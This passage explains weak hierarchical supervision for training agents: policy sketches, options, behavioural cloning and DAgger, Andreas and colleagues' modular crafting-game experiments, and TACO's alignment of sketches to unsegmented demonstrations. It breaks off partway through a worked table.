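# Weak hierarchical supervision: policy sketches and hierarchical imitation learning

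## What is weak hierarchical supervision, and what does it replace?

Weak hierarchical supervision is a way of training an agent (usually a neural network that controls a robot or a character in a simulated world) in which people tell it which subtasks make up a task, without having to specify the right action at each moment. The agent learns how to carry out the subtasks itself. A subtask is a named part of the task, such as "get wood", that takes several elementary actions. The supervisor may list all the subtasks in advance or name only the next one. The idea draws on reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and on imitation learning, where it copies an expert. Both methods have trouble with long tasks, for different reasons.

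### A reward that comes only at the end

A crafting game from *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) illustrates most of the vocabulary. The game is two-dimensional and inspired by Minecraft, with raw materials scattered among crafting stations. The agent can face an object and execute an action called USE. On raw material, USE adds the material to the agent's inventory; at a crafting station, it combines or transforms what the agent carries. In one task, "make planks", the agent has to get wood and then use the toolshed.

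At each time step the agent observes the *state* (roughly, what is nearby and what it carries) and chooses a *primitive action*, such as a step to the left or USE. Its *policy*, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. After every action the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. A run from a fresh start to the finish or a time limit is an *episode*, and the number of steps it may take is the *horizon*. Learning means changing the policy so as to raise the expected value of

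$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Andreas and colleagues set it to 0.9, so a reward twenty steps away is worth about an eighth of an immediate one.

In the crafting game the reward is *sparse*: the agent earns it for finished planks but gets nothing for picking up wood. An untrained agent acts roughly at random. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a one-in-twenty chance of completing each successive subtask before time runs out. It would then complete two subtasks in a row about once in 400 episodes, which is tolerable. But "get gem", the longest task in the game, has five subtasks (get wood, use workbench, get iron, use toolshed, use axe), and the agent would complete all five about once in 3.2 million episodes. The agent learns almost nothing from the failures, because the usual update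 makes an action more likely in proportion to how far the return exceeded expectations, and when every return so far is zero, none exceeds them. Andreas and colleagues report that on tasks with four or five subtasks, an agent that starts from random behaviour "essentially never discovers the reward signal".

The same thing happens in games that nobody designed to demonstrate it. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must reach a staircase, fetch a key, go back and open a door, which takes more than 200 primitive actions even with perfect play. Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, note that the standard algorithms of 2015 and 2016 often scored 0 on it.

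The small chances multiply, but a designer can prevent this by rewarding the agent for getting wood as well as for making planks. On the same made-up odds, the agent would stumble on wood after about twenty episodes and, once it could fetch wood reliably, on the toolshed after about twenty more. A reward for completing a subtask, separate from the reward for the task, is called a *pseudo-reward*. However, somebody has to write code that detects when the subtask is complete. In a game with an inventory, this takes one line. For a robot that works from camera images, detecting "has got wood" could be a whole project. Andreas and colleagues give this dependence on hand-engineered signals as a reason to look for a weaker form of supervision.

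### Subtasks as options

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gives the standard formal treatment of a subtask as a unit of behaviour, which it calls an *option*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the setting just described, with states, actions, rewards, and fixed probabilities of moving between states.) An option is a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta\rangle$, where the initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the option may start, the policy $\pi$ picks actions while it runs, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that it ends on reaching state $s$. In the paper's example of opening a door, the option can start wherever there is a door, its policy reaches for, grasps and turns the knob, and it ends when the door is open. An option for "get wood" could start anywhere, walk to the nearest wood, execute USE, and end once the inventory holds wood.

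Choosing the next option is then a separate decision problem with far fewer decisions. The *meta-controller* is the part of the agent that makes these choices, and a *subpolicy* is the policy that acts while one subtask is active. Le and colleagues test their methods on a maze of sixteen rooms where the shortest route takes at least 45 steps. An agent that plans the same route room by room makes only about ten to twelve choices of direction, each followed for about five steps.

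Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) say in *Discovering Temporal Structure* that a shorter chain of decisions helps with exploration, because the agent can search over subtasks instead of single steps, and with credit assignment, because a failure is easier to trace to one of ten decisions than to one of several hundred. They also point to transfer, since an agent that can get wood for planks can get wood for sticks. But they warn that a decomposition that fits the task badly can slow learning or lead to a worse policy than the agent would have found without it.

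This leaves open where the options come from. Le and colleagues observe that work in this tradition often assumes a useful, fully defined set already exists, so the agent only has to learn when to use each option. In weak hierarchical supervision, the agent instead gets the names of the subtasks, perhaps in the right order, and has to learn the behaviour behind them. Andreas and colleagues therefore simplify the option. Their subpolicies can start in any state and have no separate rule for ending. Each subpolicy has one extra action, STOP, which passes control to the next subpolicy in the list, and it must learn when to use it.

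### Copying an expert

Imitation learning avoids the search for reward. Its simplest form is *behavioural cloning*. A person plays "make planks" many times, a program records each state and the action the player took in it, and a classifier learns to predict the action from the state. This is ordinary supervised learning, like training a classifier to label photographs.

Behavioural cloning differs from labelling photographs because the classifier's outputs determine which inputs it sees next. An expert player never enters the far corner with an empty inventory, so the recordings contain no such state. If the clone ends up there after one wrong turn, it has no example to follow. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classical bound on the resulting extra cost. If the clone errs with probability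 $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's states, and each step costs at most 1, then its total cost over $T$ steps exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\epsilon$. One factor of $T$ arises because the first error can come at any step, and the other because the clone may incur extra cost at every step after that. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the extra cost can be up to 10, whereas a naive count of errors would suggest 0.1.

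Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The first round is plain cloning. In each later round, the learner plays, optionally with the expert taking over some fraction of the moves, and the expert labels each state the learner visited with the action he or she would have taken. The learner then trains again on all the old and new pairs, which now include the expert's action for the corner with the empty inventory.

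After enough rounds, the bound on extra cost becomes roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ now measures disagreement with the expert on the states the learners visit, and $u$ is the most extra cost one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the crafting game, $u$ should be small because a wrong step can usually be undone by stepping back. In Le and colleagues' maze, some cells contain lava, which ends the episode. When one mistake can lose everything left in the episode, $u$ may be as large as $T$, which makes DAgger's guarantee no better than cloning's.

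Textbooks still motivate DAgger this way. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), for instance, presents it as behavioural cloning with an interactive loop added. However, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the quadratic growth in the performance gap between clone and expert comes partly from the loss function used in the older analysis. The gap grows only linearly with the horizon if the clone is trained with the logarithmic loss, one policy serves all time steps, the expert is deterministic, and the learner's class of policies contains the expert's. Online methods such as DAgger cannot improve on that without further assumptions. If the expert acts partly at random, the quadratic term can return. In the paper's experiments, clones of a simulated walker and of an Atari player did no worse over longer horizons. Foster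 and colleagues still think that querying the expert online probably helps in practice, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to capture. Drift is therefore a real hazard, but the performance gap does not grow quadratically for every cloned policy.

The expert's time matters more for weak hierarchical supervision. Cloning needs complete demonstrations of the task. DAgger needs the expert to give a correct action for each state in repeated runs where the learner makes mistakes. In one of Ross and colleagues' experiments, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a near-optimal planning program, which doesn't get tired as a person would.

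### What people have to supply

Reward functions and demonstrations are the two customary ways of specifying a task for a learning agent, as Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) observe in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, and both can demand skill that the person in charge does not have. A sports coach often cannot perform the move that he or she is correcting. An earlier survey by the same group, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), groups policy sketches with labels for the next subtask, as guidance that may ask less of people than step-by-step demonstration. A *policy sketch* is an ordered list of subtask names and nothing else. For "make planks", the main possibilities look like this:

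| Kind of supervision | What somebody supplies | What the agent still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at the end only | A test for planks | Everything, including the fact that wood matters |
| Policy sketch | The list "get wood, use toolshed", plus the test for planks | What the two names mean and when each subtask ends |
| High-level labels | The right subtask in states the agent reaches: "get wood" with an empty inventory, "use toolshed" with wood in it | Which actions accomplish the subtask |
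| Pseudo-reward per subtask | A detector for wood in the inventory and another for use of the toolshed | Which actions set off each detector |
| Demonstrations with marked boundaries | Recorded games, and the step in each at which "get wood" ends | What to do in states the player never visited |
| Action label at every step | The right primitive action throughout the learner's own runs | How to carry the answers over to new states |

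The rows are ordered by how much of the solution the supervisor provides, from least to most, but human effort need not follow the same order. In the crafting game, a detector for wood takes a minute to write, and a hundred evenings of high-level labelling would take far longer. With a camera and a real woodpile, the detector could easily take more work than the labelling. Le and colleagues point out that in Montezuma's Revenge, a person could give the sequence of four subtasks once, along with simple detectors, and a program could then produce all the high-level labels.

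These kinds of supervision can be combined, and some work only in combination. High-level labels teach the meta-controller which subtask to choose, but the subpolicies need a separate learning signal, which Le and colleagues supply as either action labels or pseudo-rewards. A sketch is useless without a reward at the end of the task, because "get wood" is an arbitrary symbol to the agent. The symbol acquires meaning only because it also appears in the sketches for other tasks (the sketch for "make sticks" is "get wood, use workbench") and the agent must use the same subpolicy for it each time.

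"Weak" describes how much the supervision specifies, not how reliable it is, so a sketch can be entirely correct and still be weak. People provide the structure of the task, and the agent works out how to carry it out. Sketches and high-level labels are the clear cases. Pseudo-rewards are a borderline case because they leave the actions open but define success in each subtask. Andreas and colleagues count them among the things a designer with a sketch doesn't need.

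One question is how much of the *specification burden* weak supervision removes and how much it only moves elsewhere. This burden is everything people must supply before the agent can learn the intended task: labels, rewards, detectors, vocabularies and demonstrations. Andreas and colleagues write that non-experts can easily provide sketches, and listing two names does look easier than supplying several hundred action labels, but they did not test this with non-experts in their experiments. Somebody also had to choose the names, write the test for planks and build a world in which the agent could fail many times without consequence.

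The other question is which choices within a subtask the rest of the training determines and which it leaves to chance. Klissarov and colleagues call a solution modular if one can reuse it without concern for exactly how it solves its subtask, and Le and colleagues note that an agent can succeed at the whole task without matching the expert's actions within each part. The supervision takes little effort to provide largely because it leaves the agent this freedom. But "get wood" does not specify which wood to get, what route to take, or what the agent may use up or break on the way, and the person who wrote it may well have preferences about all three.

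## How does an agent learn from subtask names alone?

The agent that Andreas and colleagues built never processes the words in a sketch, so it would learn just as well if "symbol 3" replaced "get wood" in every sketch. It learns only from the reward for each finished task and from the recurrence of the same symbol in the sketches for different tasks.

### One network per name

The crafting game has ten tasks, and their sketches use eight names: "get wood", "get iron", "get grass", "use toolshed", "use workbench", "use factory", "use bridge" and "use axe". Each name $b$ has its own subpolicy $\pi_b$, a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units and random starting weights. The network takes features of the current state as input and outputs a probability for each primitive action and for STOP.

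To attempt a task $\tau$ with the sketch $(b_1, b_2, \dots)$, the agent runs the subpolicies in sketch order. It keeps a counter $i$, which starts at the first name, and at every step it samples from $\pi_{b_i}$. A primitive action changes the world and leaves the counter alone, while STOP advances the counter and leaves the world alone. If $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, then

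$$(s, b_i)\to(s', b_i)\quad\text{with probability}\quad \sum_a \pi_{b_i}(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

$$(s, b_i)\to(s, b_{i+1})\quad\text{with probability}\quad \pi_{b_i}(\text{STOP}\mid s)$$

The resulting policy for the whole task, written $\Pi_\tau$, has no memory except the counter. The method depends on withholding both the counter and the task's identity from the subpolicies. In any given state, "get wood" therefore assigns the same probability to each action whether the agent is making planks or sticks.

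### How two rewards give "get wood" a meaning

Training adjusts the weights of all the subpolicies together to maximise the expected discounted reward, summed over tasks:

$$J=\sum_\tau J(\Pi_\tau)=\sum_\tau \mathbb{E}_{\Pi_\tau}\Big[\sum_i \gamma^i R_\tau(s_i)\Big]$$

Here $R_\tau$ is the reward for task $\tau$ alone, and no term in the sum refers to picking up wood. The agent uses the same "get wood" subpolicy to make planks ("get wood, use toolshed") and sticks ("get wood, use workbench"), and it has to infer from the results that "get wood" should mean fetching wood.

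Suppose the two station subpolicies have already learned to walk to their station and use it, and can do nothing else. The behaviour of the "get wood" subpolicy then decides which tasks succeed:

| What the "get wood" subpolicy does | Planks | Sticks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up wood, then chooses STOP | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Picks up wood, uses the toolshed, then chooses STOP | Yes | No | 1 |
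| Picks up wood, uses the workbench, then chooses STOP | No | Yes | 1 |
| Chooses STOP at once | No | No | 0 |

If planks were the only task, the top two rows would tie, and luck early in training would determine which behaviour the agent learned. Adding the sticks task breaks the tie, because an agent that has already turned its wood into planks arrives at the workbench without the wood it needs.

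The agent gets to the top row through many small updates. A standard policy-gradient method plays an episode and then changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_i\mid s_i)\,\big(q_i - c(s_i)\big)$$

where $q_i$ is the discounted reward that the agent actually collected from step $i$ onwards, and $c(s_i)$ is a prediction of that figure by a second learned function, the *critic*. The gradient of $\log\pi$ points towards weights that make the chosen action more likely. An action therefore becomes more likely if the result beat the prediction and less likely if it fell short. For the weights $\theta_b$ of one subpolicy in a sketch-guided agent, Andreas and colleagues add up these terms across tasks:

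$$\nabla_{\theta_b} J=\sum_\tau\sum_i \nabla_{\theta_b}\log\pi_b(a_{\tau i}\mid s_{\tau i})\,\big(q_i-c_\tau(s_{\tau i})\big)$$

The inner sum covers only the steps at which $\pi_b$ was active, and each task has its own critic $c_\tau$.

Suppose the agent executes USE on some wood while "get wood" is active, and finishes its planks ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return at pickup is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. If the critic for planks predicted 0.10, the update makes USE more likely, scaled by the difference of 0.25. In another episode, the agent picks up wood and finishes sticks fourteen steps later, for a return of about 0.23. If the prediction was again 0.10, the update changes the same weights in the same direction, scaled by 0.13. Choosing STOP with wood in the inventory also becomes more likely in both tasks. Walking on to the toolshed and using it before STOP becomes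 more likely in planks episodes but less likely in sticks episodes, so those updates oppose each other and "get wood" keeps the behaviour both tasks need.

The table assumes, though, that the toolshed and workbench subpolicies don't fetch their own wood. If both had learned to, an idle "get wood" would also complete both tasks. The shared weights make this unlikely but not impossible, because the agent would have to learn wood-fetching twice, from about half as many episodes each time, whereas "get wood" can learn it from both tasks at once. This advantage is large in the full game, where eight of the ten sketches contain "get wood". "Use bridge" and "use axe" each appear in only one sketch, so no second task constrains them, and each comes to mean whatever still needs doing after the earlier subtasks end. Sharing narrows down what a name can mean, but some differences in behaviour can't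 be detected with any set of sketches.

The person who writes the sketches is therefore mainly supplying consistent names. If one sketch used "get wood" and another used "fetch timber", two networks would learn the same skill separately. If one name covered two behaviours that conflict in the same state, training on the two tasks would push the same weights in opposite directions. In the survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, Crawshaw (2020) describes this as negative transfer, where improving performance on one task worsens it on another. A name can still cover some variety. "Use workbench" has to work with wood alone for sticks and with wood and iron for shears, but the subpolicy can respond to the difference because the state includes the inventory.

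### Why each task needs its own critic

Andreas and colleagues reject giving each subpolicy its own critic, because the critic would have no well-defined value to estimate. The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from there, which depends on the reward it is working towards and what it will do next. "Get wood" is part of many tasks with different rewards and different next steps, so it has no single value in any state.

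Suppose the agent has just picked up wood beside the toolshed, far from the workbench. The expected return might be 0.8 if it is making planks and 0.2 if it is making sticks. If the tasks came up equally often, a critic for "get wood" would learn to predict about 0.5. A typical planks episode would then look 0.3 better than expected and a typical sticks episode 0.3 worse, so the agent would strengthen or weaken its actions according to the task, even if the actions themselves were no better or worse than usual. These errors average out over enough episodes because the critic's prediction does not depend on which action the agent chose, but until then they can obscure the differences between good and bad actions.

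With one critic per task, each prediction has a definite target. Each critic is a linear function of the state features, trained to reduce the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(q_i-c_\tau(s_i))^2$. The choice of critic made a large difference. Slides for a talk by Andreas and colleagues list a reward of .40 with one critic per subpolicy and .89 with one per task. In the paper, Andreas and colleagues also test simpler critics. With one constant prediction for all tasks and states, the agent reached less than half of the full method's performance after three million episodes. It did better when the prediction could vary with the task or with the state, and best when it could vary with both.

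### Short sketches first

Even with shared subpolicies, an untrained agent that attempts "get gem" must complete five subtasks by luck before it receives a reward. Andreas and colleagues therefore use a *curriculum*, a schedule that begins with easy tasks and adds harder ones.

The schedule has a maximum sketch length, which starts at one. When the agent's average reward on every task up to that length reaches 0.8, out of a possible 1, the maximum rises by one. The crafting game has no one-step tasks, so in effect training starts with the four two-step ones: planks, sticks, cloth and rope. The agent practises each allowed task in proportion to $1-\hat r_\tau$, where $\hat r_\tau$ is its recent average reward on that task. If the averages were 0.9 for planks, 0.9 for rope, 0.7 for cloth and 0.5 for sticks, the agent would spend half its episodes on sticks, 30 per cent on cloth and 10 per cent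 on each of the others. It plays with its current subpolicies until it has filled a batch of 2,000 samples, updates all the subpolicies and critics involved, and starts a new batch.

This weighting should also help against lopsided solutions. Suppose the agent has learned the version of "get wood" in the second row of the table above, which makes the planks itself. The agent then succeeds at making planks but fails at making sticks, so it spends nearly all its practice on sticks, where the detour to the toolshed never leads to a reward. It cannot move on to longer sketches until its performance on sticks recovers. In the experiments, both parts of the schedule helped. When Andreas and colleagues let the agent sample uniformly from tasks of the target length, it learned slowly.

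The curriculum works as well as it does partly because, after the two-step stage, no sketch in the crafting game introduces more than one new name. "Make bridge" adds "get iron", "get gold" adds "use bridge", "get gem" adds "use axe", and the other longer sketches only recombine names the agent has already practised. If the agent completes each of the first four parts of "get gem" 95 per cent of the time and has a 5 per cent chance of completing the last, it succeeds about once in 25 episodes. An untrained agent would need millions of episodes to succeed once.

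Someone has to provide those easier tasks. A person who wanted an agent only to collect gems would have to think of other tasks that share its subtasks, then write a sketch for each and a success test to supply the reward. A sketch of five names takes a few seconds to write, but the tests take longer. In a game that already has recipes for planks, rope and bridges, all this takes little work. With a robot, each additional task could require a new way to detect success.

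### Crafting, mazes and a cliff

Andreas and colleagues tested the method in three simulated worlds. The crafting game has the richest structure, with sketches of two to five names. The second world is a maze of rooms, where a sketch lists two or three directions, such as "right, down", that always lead to a goal room, though not necessarily by the shortest route. Some doors are locked, so the agent must first pick up a key. Sensors on its four sides measure the distance to keys, open doors and closed doors. A single subpolicy for "right" must work in all these cases, in mazes whose size and doors vary at random.

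In the third world, a simulated four-legged robot walks along a winding path above a drop, and its sketches list compass directions. The robot controls its joints with continuous commands and has to learn to walk before it can follow a direction. This shows that the method also works outside grid worlds with a few possible moves. The cliff world is weaker evidence about sparse rewards, because the robot collects a small reward for progress along the path. The abstract describes rewards that arrive only after several subgoals, which fits the crafting game and the maze but not the cliff.

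The comparison covered four other learners. The *independent* learner trains a separate policy for each task. The *joint* learner trains one policy for all tasks, with a representation of the complete sketch as an extra input. The *Q automaton* uses a single network to estimate the value of each action from the state and the current subtask name. *Option-critic* tries to discover useful options without any names. The sketch-guided agent (*modular* in the paper) earned more reward than all four in all three worlds. In the crafting game, its reward rose in steps as the curriculum introduced longer sketches.

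The table shows the share of crafting tasks each agent completed after training. The last two columns cover two tasks that the agents did not see in training.

| Agent | All ten tasks trained together | New tasks, sketch supplied, no further learning | New tasks, no sketch, further learning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | .89 | .77 | .76 |
| Joint | .49 | .01 | not applicable |
| Independent | .44 | not applicable | .01 |
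| Option-critic | .47 | not applicable | .42 |

The most informative comparison in the first column is between the modular and joint agents, because both had the sketches. The joint agent received them as input and completed .49 of the tasks, hardly more than the agents that received no sketches. The modular agent used them to determine which weights the tasks should share, and completed .89. The gain evidently depended on building the sketches into the agent's structure, since supplying them as input was not enough. The joint and independent learners used the same curriculum as the modular agent, so the schedule does not explain the gap.

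Four of the ten tasks have only two steps, so an agent that mastered those and little else would score about .4. The baselines' averages are consistent with this, but we can't tell from an average which tasks an agent completed.

Crawshaw reports that policy sketches outperform unsupervised option discovery. The figures support this, with the modular agent scoring .89 and option-critic .47. But option-critic was not given sketches, so it had to learn that the tasks shared parts and where those parts began and ended. The gap therefore reflects the combined effect of the subtask names, their order, and the modular design.

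### Two tasks the agent had not seen

For the last two columns, Andreas and colleagues held out "make bed" and "make axe", both with sketches of four names, and trained on the other eight tasks. In the *zero-shot* test, the modular agent received the sketch for a new task and ran the subpolicies in that order without further training. Its completion rate was .77. In the *adaptation* test, it received no sketch and used reinforcement learning to find a suitable sequence, choosing subtask names as its actions. Its completion rate was .76. A sketch for the new task therefore saved the agent some practice but barely changed the final result. There are 4,096 ways to fill four places with eight names, but the agent could see the state before each choice, so it did not have to try whole sequences blindly.

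Option-critic has a gap in one of these two columns because it learns without subtask names and so cannot follow a sketch. The joint agent has a gap because it cannot act without a sketch, and it scored .01 because it completed almost nothing when given an unfamiliar one. The independent agent has a gap because it has no policy to run on a new task, and it scored .01 because it almost never found the reward when it had to learn a policy from scratch. Andreas and colleagues write that the baselines got no more than "negligible" reward on the held-out tasks. That is a fair description of the .01 scores but not of option-critic's .42, which is more than half of what the modular agent achieved under the same conditions.

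Two tasks are limited evidence of generalisation, and one of them is barely new. The sketch for the axe, "get wood, use workbench, get iron, use toolshed", is identical to the first four names in the sketch for "get gem". "Get gem" was a training task, so an agent that had learned it had already made axes along the way.

The bed is a better test of whether subpolicies recombine. Its sketch is "get wood, use toolshed, get grass, use workbench". In training, the agent had fetched grass only at the start of a task, and no sketch had it take grass to the workbench. The reported figure of .77 combines the two tasks. If they count equally, the agent must have made the bed in at least 54 per cent of attempts, even if it made the axe every time. So the subpolicies recombine to a useful degree, though the evidence is one new sequence in one game.

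### Do sketches do the work of subgoal rewards?

Andreas and colleagues suggest that sketches offer many of the benefits of subgoal rewards without the detectors those rewards require. This claim matters a good deal for the specification burden. The experiments show that an agent does better with both sketches and a modular design than when it lacks either. But none of the four baselines received a pseudo-reward for any subtask, so the experiments don't measure how much an agent loses by having sketches instead of subgoal rewards.

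The missing experiment would give the same modular agent an additional reward each time it finished a subtask. This could raise the share of tasks completed in joint training by at most .11, because the agent already completes .89 without the extra rewards, but it could speed up learning. At the two-step stage, the sketch-guided agent has to complete two unfamiliar subtasks in one episode before it receives any reward. On the earlier made-up odds, that takes about ten times as many episodes as an agent would need with a reward for each subtask. The extra episodes matter little in a fast simulation, but on a physical robot they could well decide the choice of method.

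Later experiments in the same crafting world come closest to filling the gap. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2020) encoded the ten tasks as *reward machines*, which are diagrams of a task's stages. A detected event, such as getting wood, moves the agent from one stage to the next. One of their methods trains an option for each transition and gives it a reward of 1 when the event occurs. Another uses every step the agent takes to update its estimates for all stages of the task, so an agent that finds iron while looking for wood can learn about getting both. On ten random maps, with six trials on each, both methods far outperformed ordinary Q-learning (a standard algorithm that estimates each action's value), which Toro Icarte and colleagues call "hopeless" in this world without help from the task's structure.

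That confirms the value of subgoal detectors but doesn't settle the comparison with sketches, because Toro Icarte and colleagues did not run the sketch-guided agent. They also stored values in tables, whereas Andreas and colleagues used neural networks, and they measured reward per step, whereas the earlier work counted completed tasks, so their results are not directly comparable to the .89.

Rewarding each subgoal separately has a weakness. In one experiment, an agent in a simulated office has to fetch coffee and deliver it. An option with its own reward for reaching coffee goes to the nearest machine, even if using another would make the whole trip shorter. The option-based method learned quickly at first but often settled on these longer routes. A sketch-guided subpolicy should be less prone to this, because its only reward comes from the finished task and every wasted step reduces that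 reward. When the agent has to collect wood, for example, training favours wood close to where it will be needed. However, the same "get wood" subpolicy serves both planks and sticks, and it has no input that distinguishes them. If the toolshed and the workbench are far apart, it can only learn a compromise.

Sketches also impose a stricter order than the tasks require. A bridge needs iron and wood, which the agent could collect in either order, but the sketch puts iron first even when wood is within reach. The person who wrote the sketch may not have meant the order as a requirement, but the sketch-guided agent has to treat it as one. A reward machine can allow both orders, and Toro Icarte and colleagues loosened the order in six of the ten crafting tasks when they translated the sketches into reward machines.

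*Explorer-Zero* (2026), a self-play method in which a proposer constructs practice tasks for language-model agents, compares training with and without subtask supervision, the kind of comparison that is missing for sketches. Supervision gave little consistent benefit on simpler tasks but substantially raised success on the most complex ones, as one would expect if its main use is to break up long chains of unlikely steps. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026), the policy itself grades each subtask from 1 to 5, and the training procedure uses the grades to distribute the reward for the whole task. These grades partly replace hand-written detectors. Agents of this kind start with a language model's knowledge of what subtask descriptions mean, whereas the crafting agent had to learn this from the rewards. How much faster it would have learned with a reward for each subtask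 is still unknown.

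## How can a sketch be matched to a demonstration with no marked boundaries?

The agent in the crafting game learned what each name in its sketches meant from rewards alone, which took millions of episodes. Recorded demonstrations can supply most of the same information. If someone records themselves doing the task "make planks" and labels the recording with the sketch "get wood, use toolshed", the data already contains the right actions. But the sketch gives no times, so the learner still has to work out which steps of the recording belong to which name.

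Some research groups still mark subtask boundaries by hand, which a sketch makes unnecessary. For *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), a study of how robot policies follow instructions, annotators gave every subtask in every demonstration a start frame, an end frame and a label. Each button-pressing episode had eight of these segments. A program then checked for gaps and overlaps, and people reviewed the segments against three camera streams and the recorded movements of the arm.

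A demonstration has $T$ time steps, each with a state and an action, and its sketch lists $L$ subtask names, where $L$ is much smaller than $T$. An *alignment* assigns one subtask to every step, in sketch order, with at least one step for each name. It switches subtasks at $L-1$ of the $T-1$ gaps between steps. There are three possible alignments for four steps and two names, and about 1.3 million for a robot recording with 200 steps and four names.

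### A method from speech recognition

Speech recognition has the same difficulty. A recording contains hundreds of short frames, its transcript contains a few sounds, and nobody has marked where each sound begins. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves et al., 2006) introduced a way to train a neural network on such data. The network outputs a probability for each label at every frame. An alignment assigns one label to each frame, and its probability is the product of those labels' probabilities. Training raises the total probability of all alignments that reduce to the correct transcript when adjacent repeats are deleted. For example, $(b_1,b_1,b_2,b_3,b_3,b_3)$ reduces to $(b_1,b_2,b_3)$.

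Shiarlis, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2018), in *TACO*, adapt this method, usually abbreviated to CTC, to demonstrations. Their version has no gaps between labels, on the assumption that subtasks follow one another without a pause. The program doesn't have to list the alignments, because it can add them up step by step. Let $\alpha_t(l)$ be the total probability of all partial alignments that have reached the $l$-th subtask at step $t$. Each of them was either in that subtask already at step $t-1$ or in the one before it, so

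$$\alpha_t(l)=p(b_l\mid \rho_t)\,\big[\alpha_{t-1}(l-1)+\alpha_{t-1}(l)\big]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the state and action at step $t$. Every alignment starts in the first subtask, so $\alpha_1(1)=1$ and the other starting values are 0. The total for the whole sketch is $\alpha_T(L)$. With 200 steps and four names, this takes 800 small calculations in place of 1.3 million products.

### Why aligning first and cloning afterwards fails

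The obvious way to use CTC is in two stages, a method Shiarlis and colleagues call CTC-BC. It first trains a CTC network to label each step of the demonstrations with a subtask. It then cuts the demonstrations wherever the most likely subtask changes, discards the network, and trains one subpolicy for each subtask by behavioural cloning on the matching pieces.

Speech recognition uses CTC to produce a transcript, so the exact moment when the network moves from one sound to the next rarely matters. In sketch matching, the sketch is already known and the goal is to find the boundaries. CTC training rewards the network for getting the subpolicy names in the right order, regardless of whether a subpolicy could learn the actions in its segment. The boundaries can therefore score well in this first stage but give the second stage, which trains the subpolicies, data that no single subpolicy can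 fit.

In Nav-World, the simplest of the four test worlds, the agent moves on a plane and visits coloured points in the order of its sketch. The better of two CTC networks labelled 89 per cent of time steps correctly there, yet the subpolicies cloned from its segments performed poorly.

Because an alignment keeps the names in order, its mistakes come in runs beside the boundaries. Suppose a demonstration has 30 steps and two boundaries, and the network puts one boundary a step late and the other two steps late. It has labelled 27 steps correctly, or 90 per cent, but both boundaries are wrong. Each boundary also supplies the only example of when to choose STOP, so both examples come from the wrong state. *Learning Task Decomposition with Ordered Memory Policy Network* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for a segmenter called compILE. In the crafting game, compILE labelled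 86 per cent of steps correctly but scored 97 out of 100 on a measure that accepts boundaries one step off, which means that nearly all its boundaries were close but many were not exact.

Misplaced boundaries can also give a subpolicy conflicting actions to imitate. After reaching the black point, an agent may head for green in one demonstration and yellow in another. If the boundaries are late, the "black" subpolicy has to fit the last movement towards black and the first movements towards green and yellow, all from almost the same state. Cloning with a squared-error loss fits the average of these movements, which may not be useful.

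Timing matters just as much when the agent acts. *Gamma* (2026), on robot tasks that require memory, notes that switching too early makes the policy skip unfinished work and switching too late stalls it. *RMBench* (2026) attributes a 16.8-point gap between its hierarchical policy and an oracle version entirely to mistimed switches. This gap is larger than the one between the same policy and the strongest competing method.

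### Letting the subpolicies find the boundaries

Shiarlis and colleagues' own method, TACO (Temporal Alignment for Control), has no separate labelling network. It finds the boundaries with the subpolicies themselves, by giving each step mainly to the subpolicy that would have been likely to act as the demonstrator did. Training maximises the joint probability of the sketch and the demonstrated actions, given the states:

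$$p(\text{sketch},\text{actions}\mid\text{states})=\sum_{\zeta}\; p(\zeta\mid \text{states})\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_{\zeta_t}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The sum runs over all alignments $\zeta$ that fit the sketch. The product on the right is the behavioural cloning objective, with each step scored by the subpolicy that $\zeta$ assigns to it. The factor $p(\zeta\mid\text{states})$ multiplies the probability of the STOP action at each step where $\zeta$ switches subpolicies by the probability of continuing at every other step. The demonstrator never performs STOP, so the program has to infer it from the switches.

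As in CTC, a running total replaces the sum. It starts with $\alpha_1(1)=\pi_{b_1}(a_1\mid s_1)$ and zero for the other subtasks, and continues with

$$\alpha_t(l)=\pi_{b_l}(a_t\mid s_t)\Big[\alpha_{t-1}(l-1)\,\pi_{b_{l-1}}(\text{STOP}\mid s_t)+\alpha_{t-1}(l)\,\big(1-\pi_{b_l}(\text{STOP}\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The first term in the bracket covers alignments in which the previous subpolicy stops on reaching $s_t$, and the second covers alignments in which the current subpolicy continues.

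Take a four-step recording of "make planks" in which the player steps left to some wood, picks it up with USE, steps right to the toolshed and executes USE again. Suppose that, partway through training, the "get wood" subpolicy gives these four actions probabilities of .9, .8, .2 and .1, and the "use toolshed" subpolicy gives them .1, .2, .7 and .9. Both choose STOP with probability .3 in every state. The running totals are:

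| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "get wood" active | .900 | .504 | .071 | .005 |
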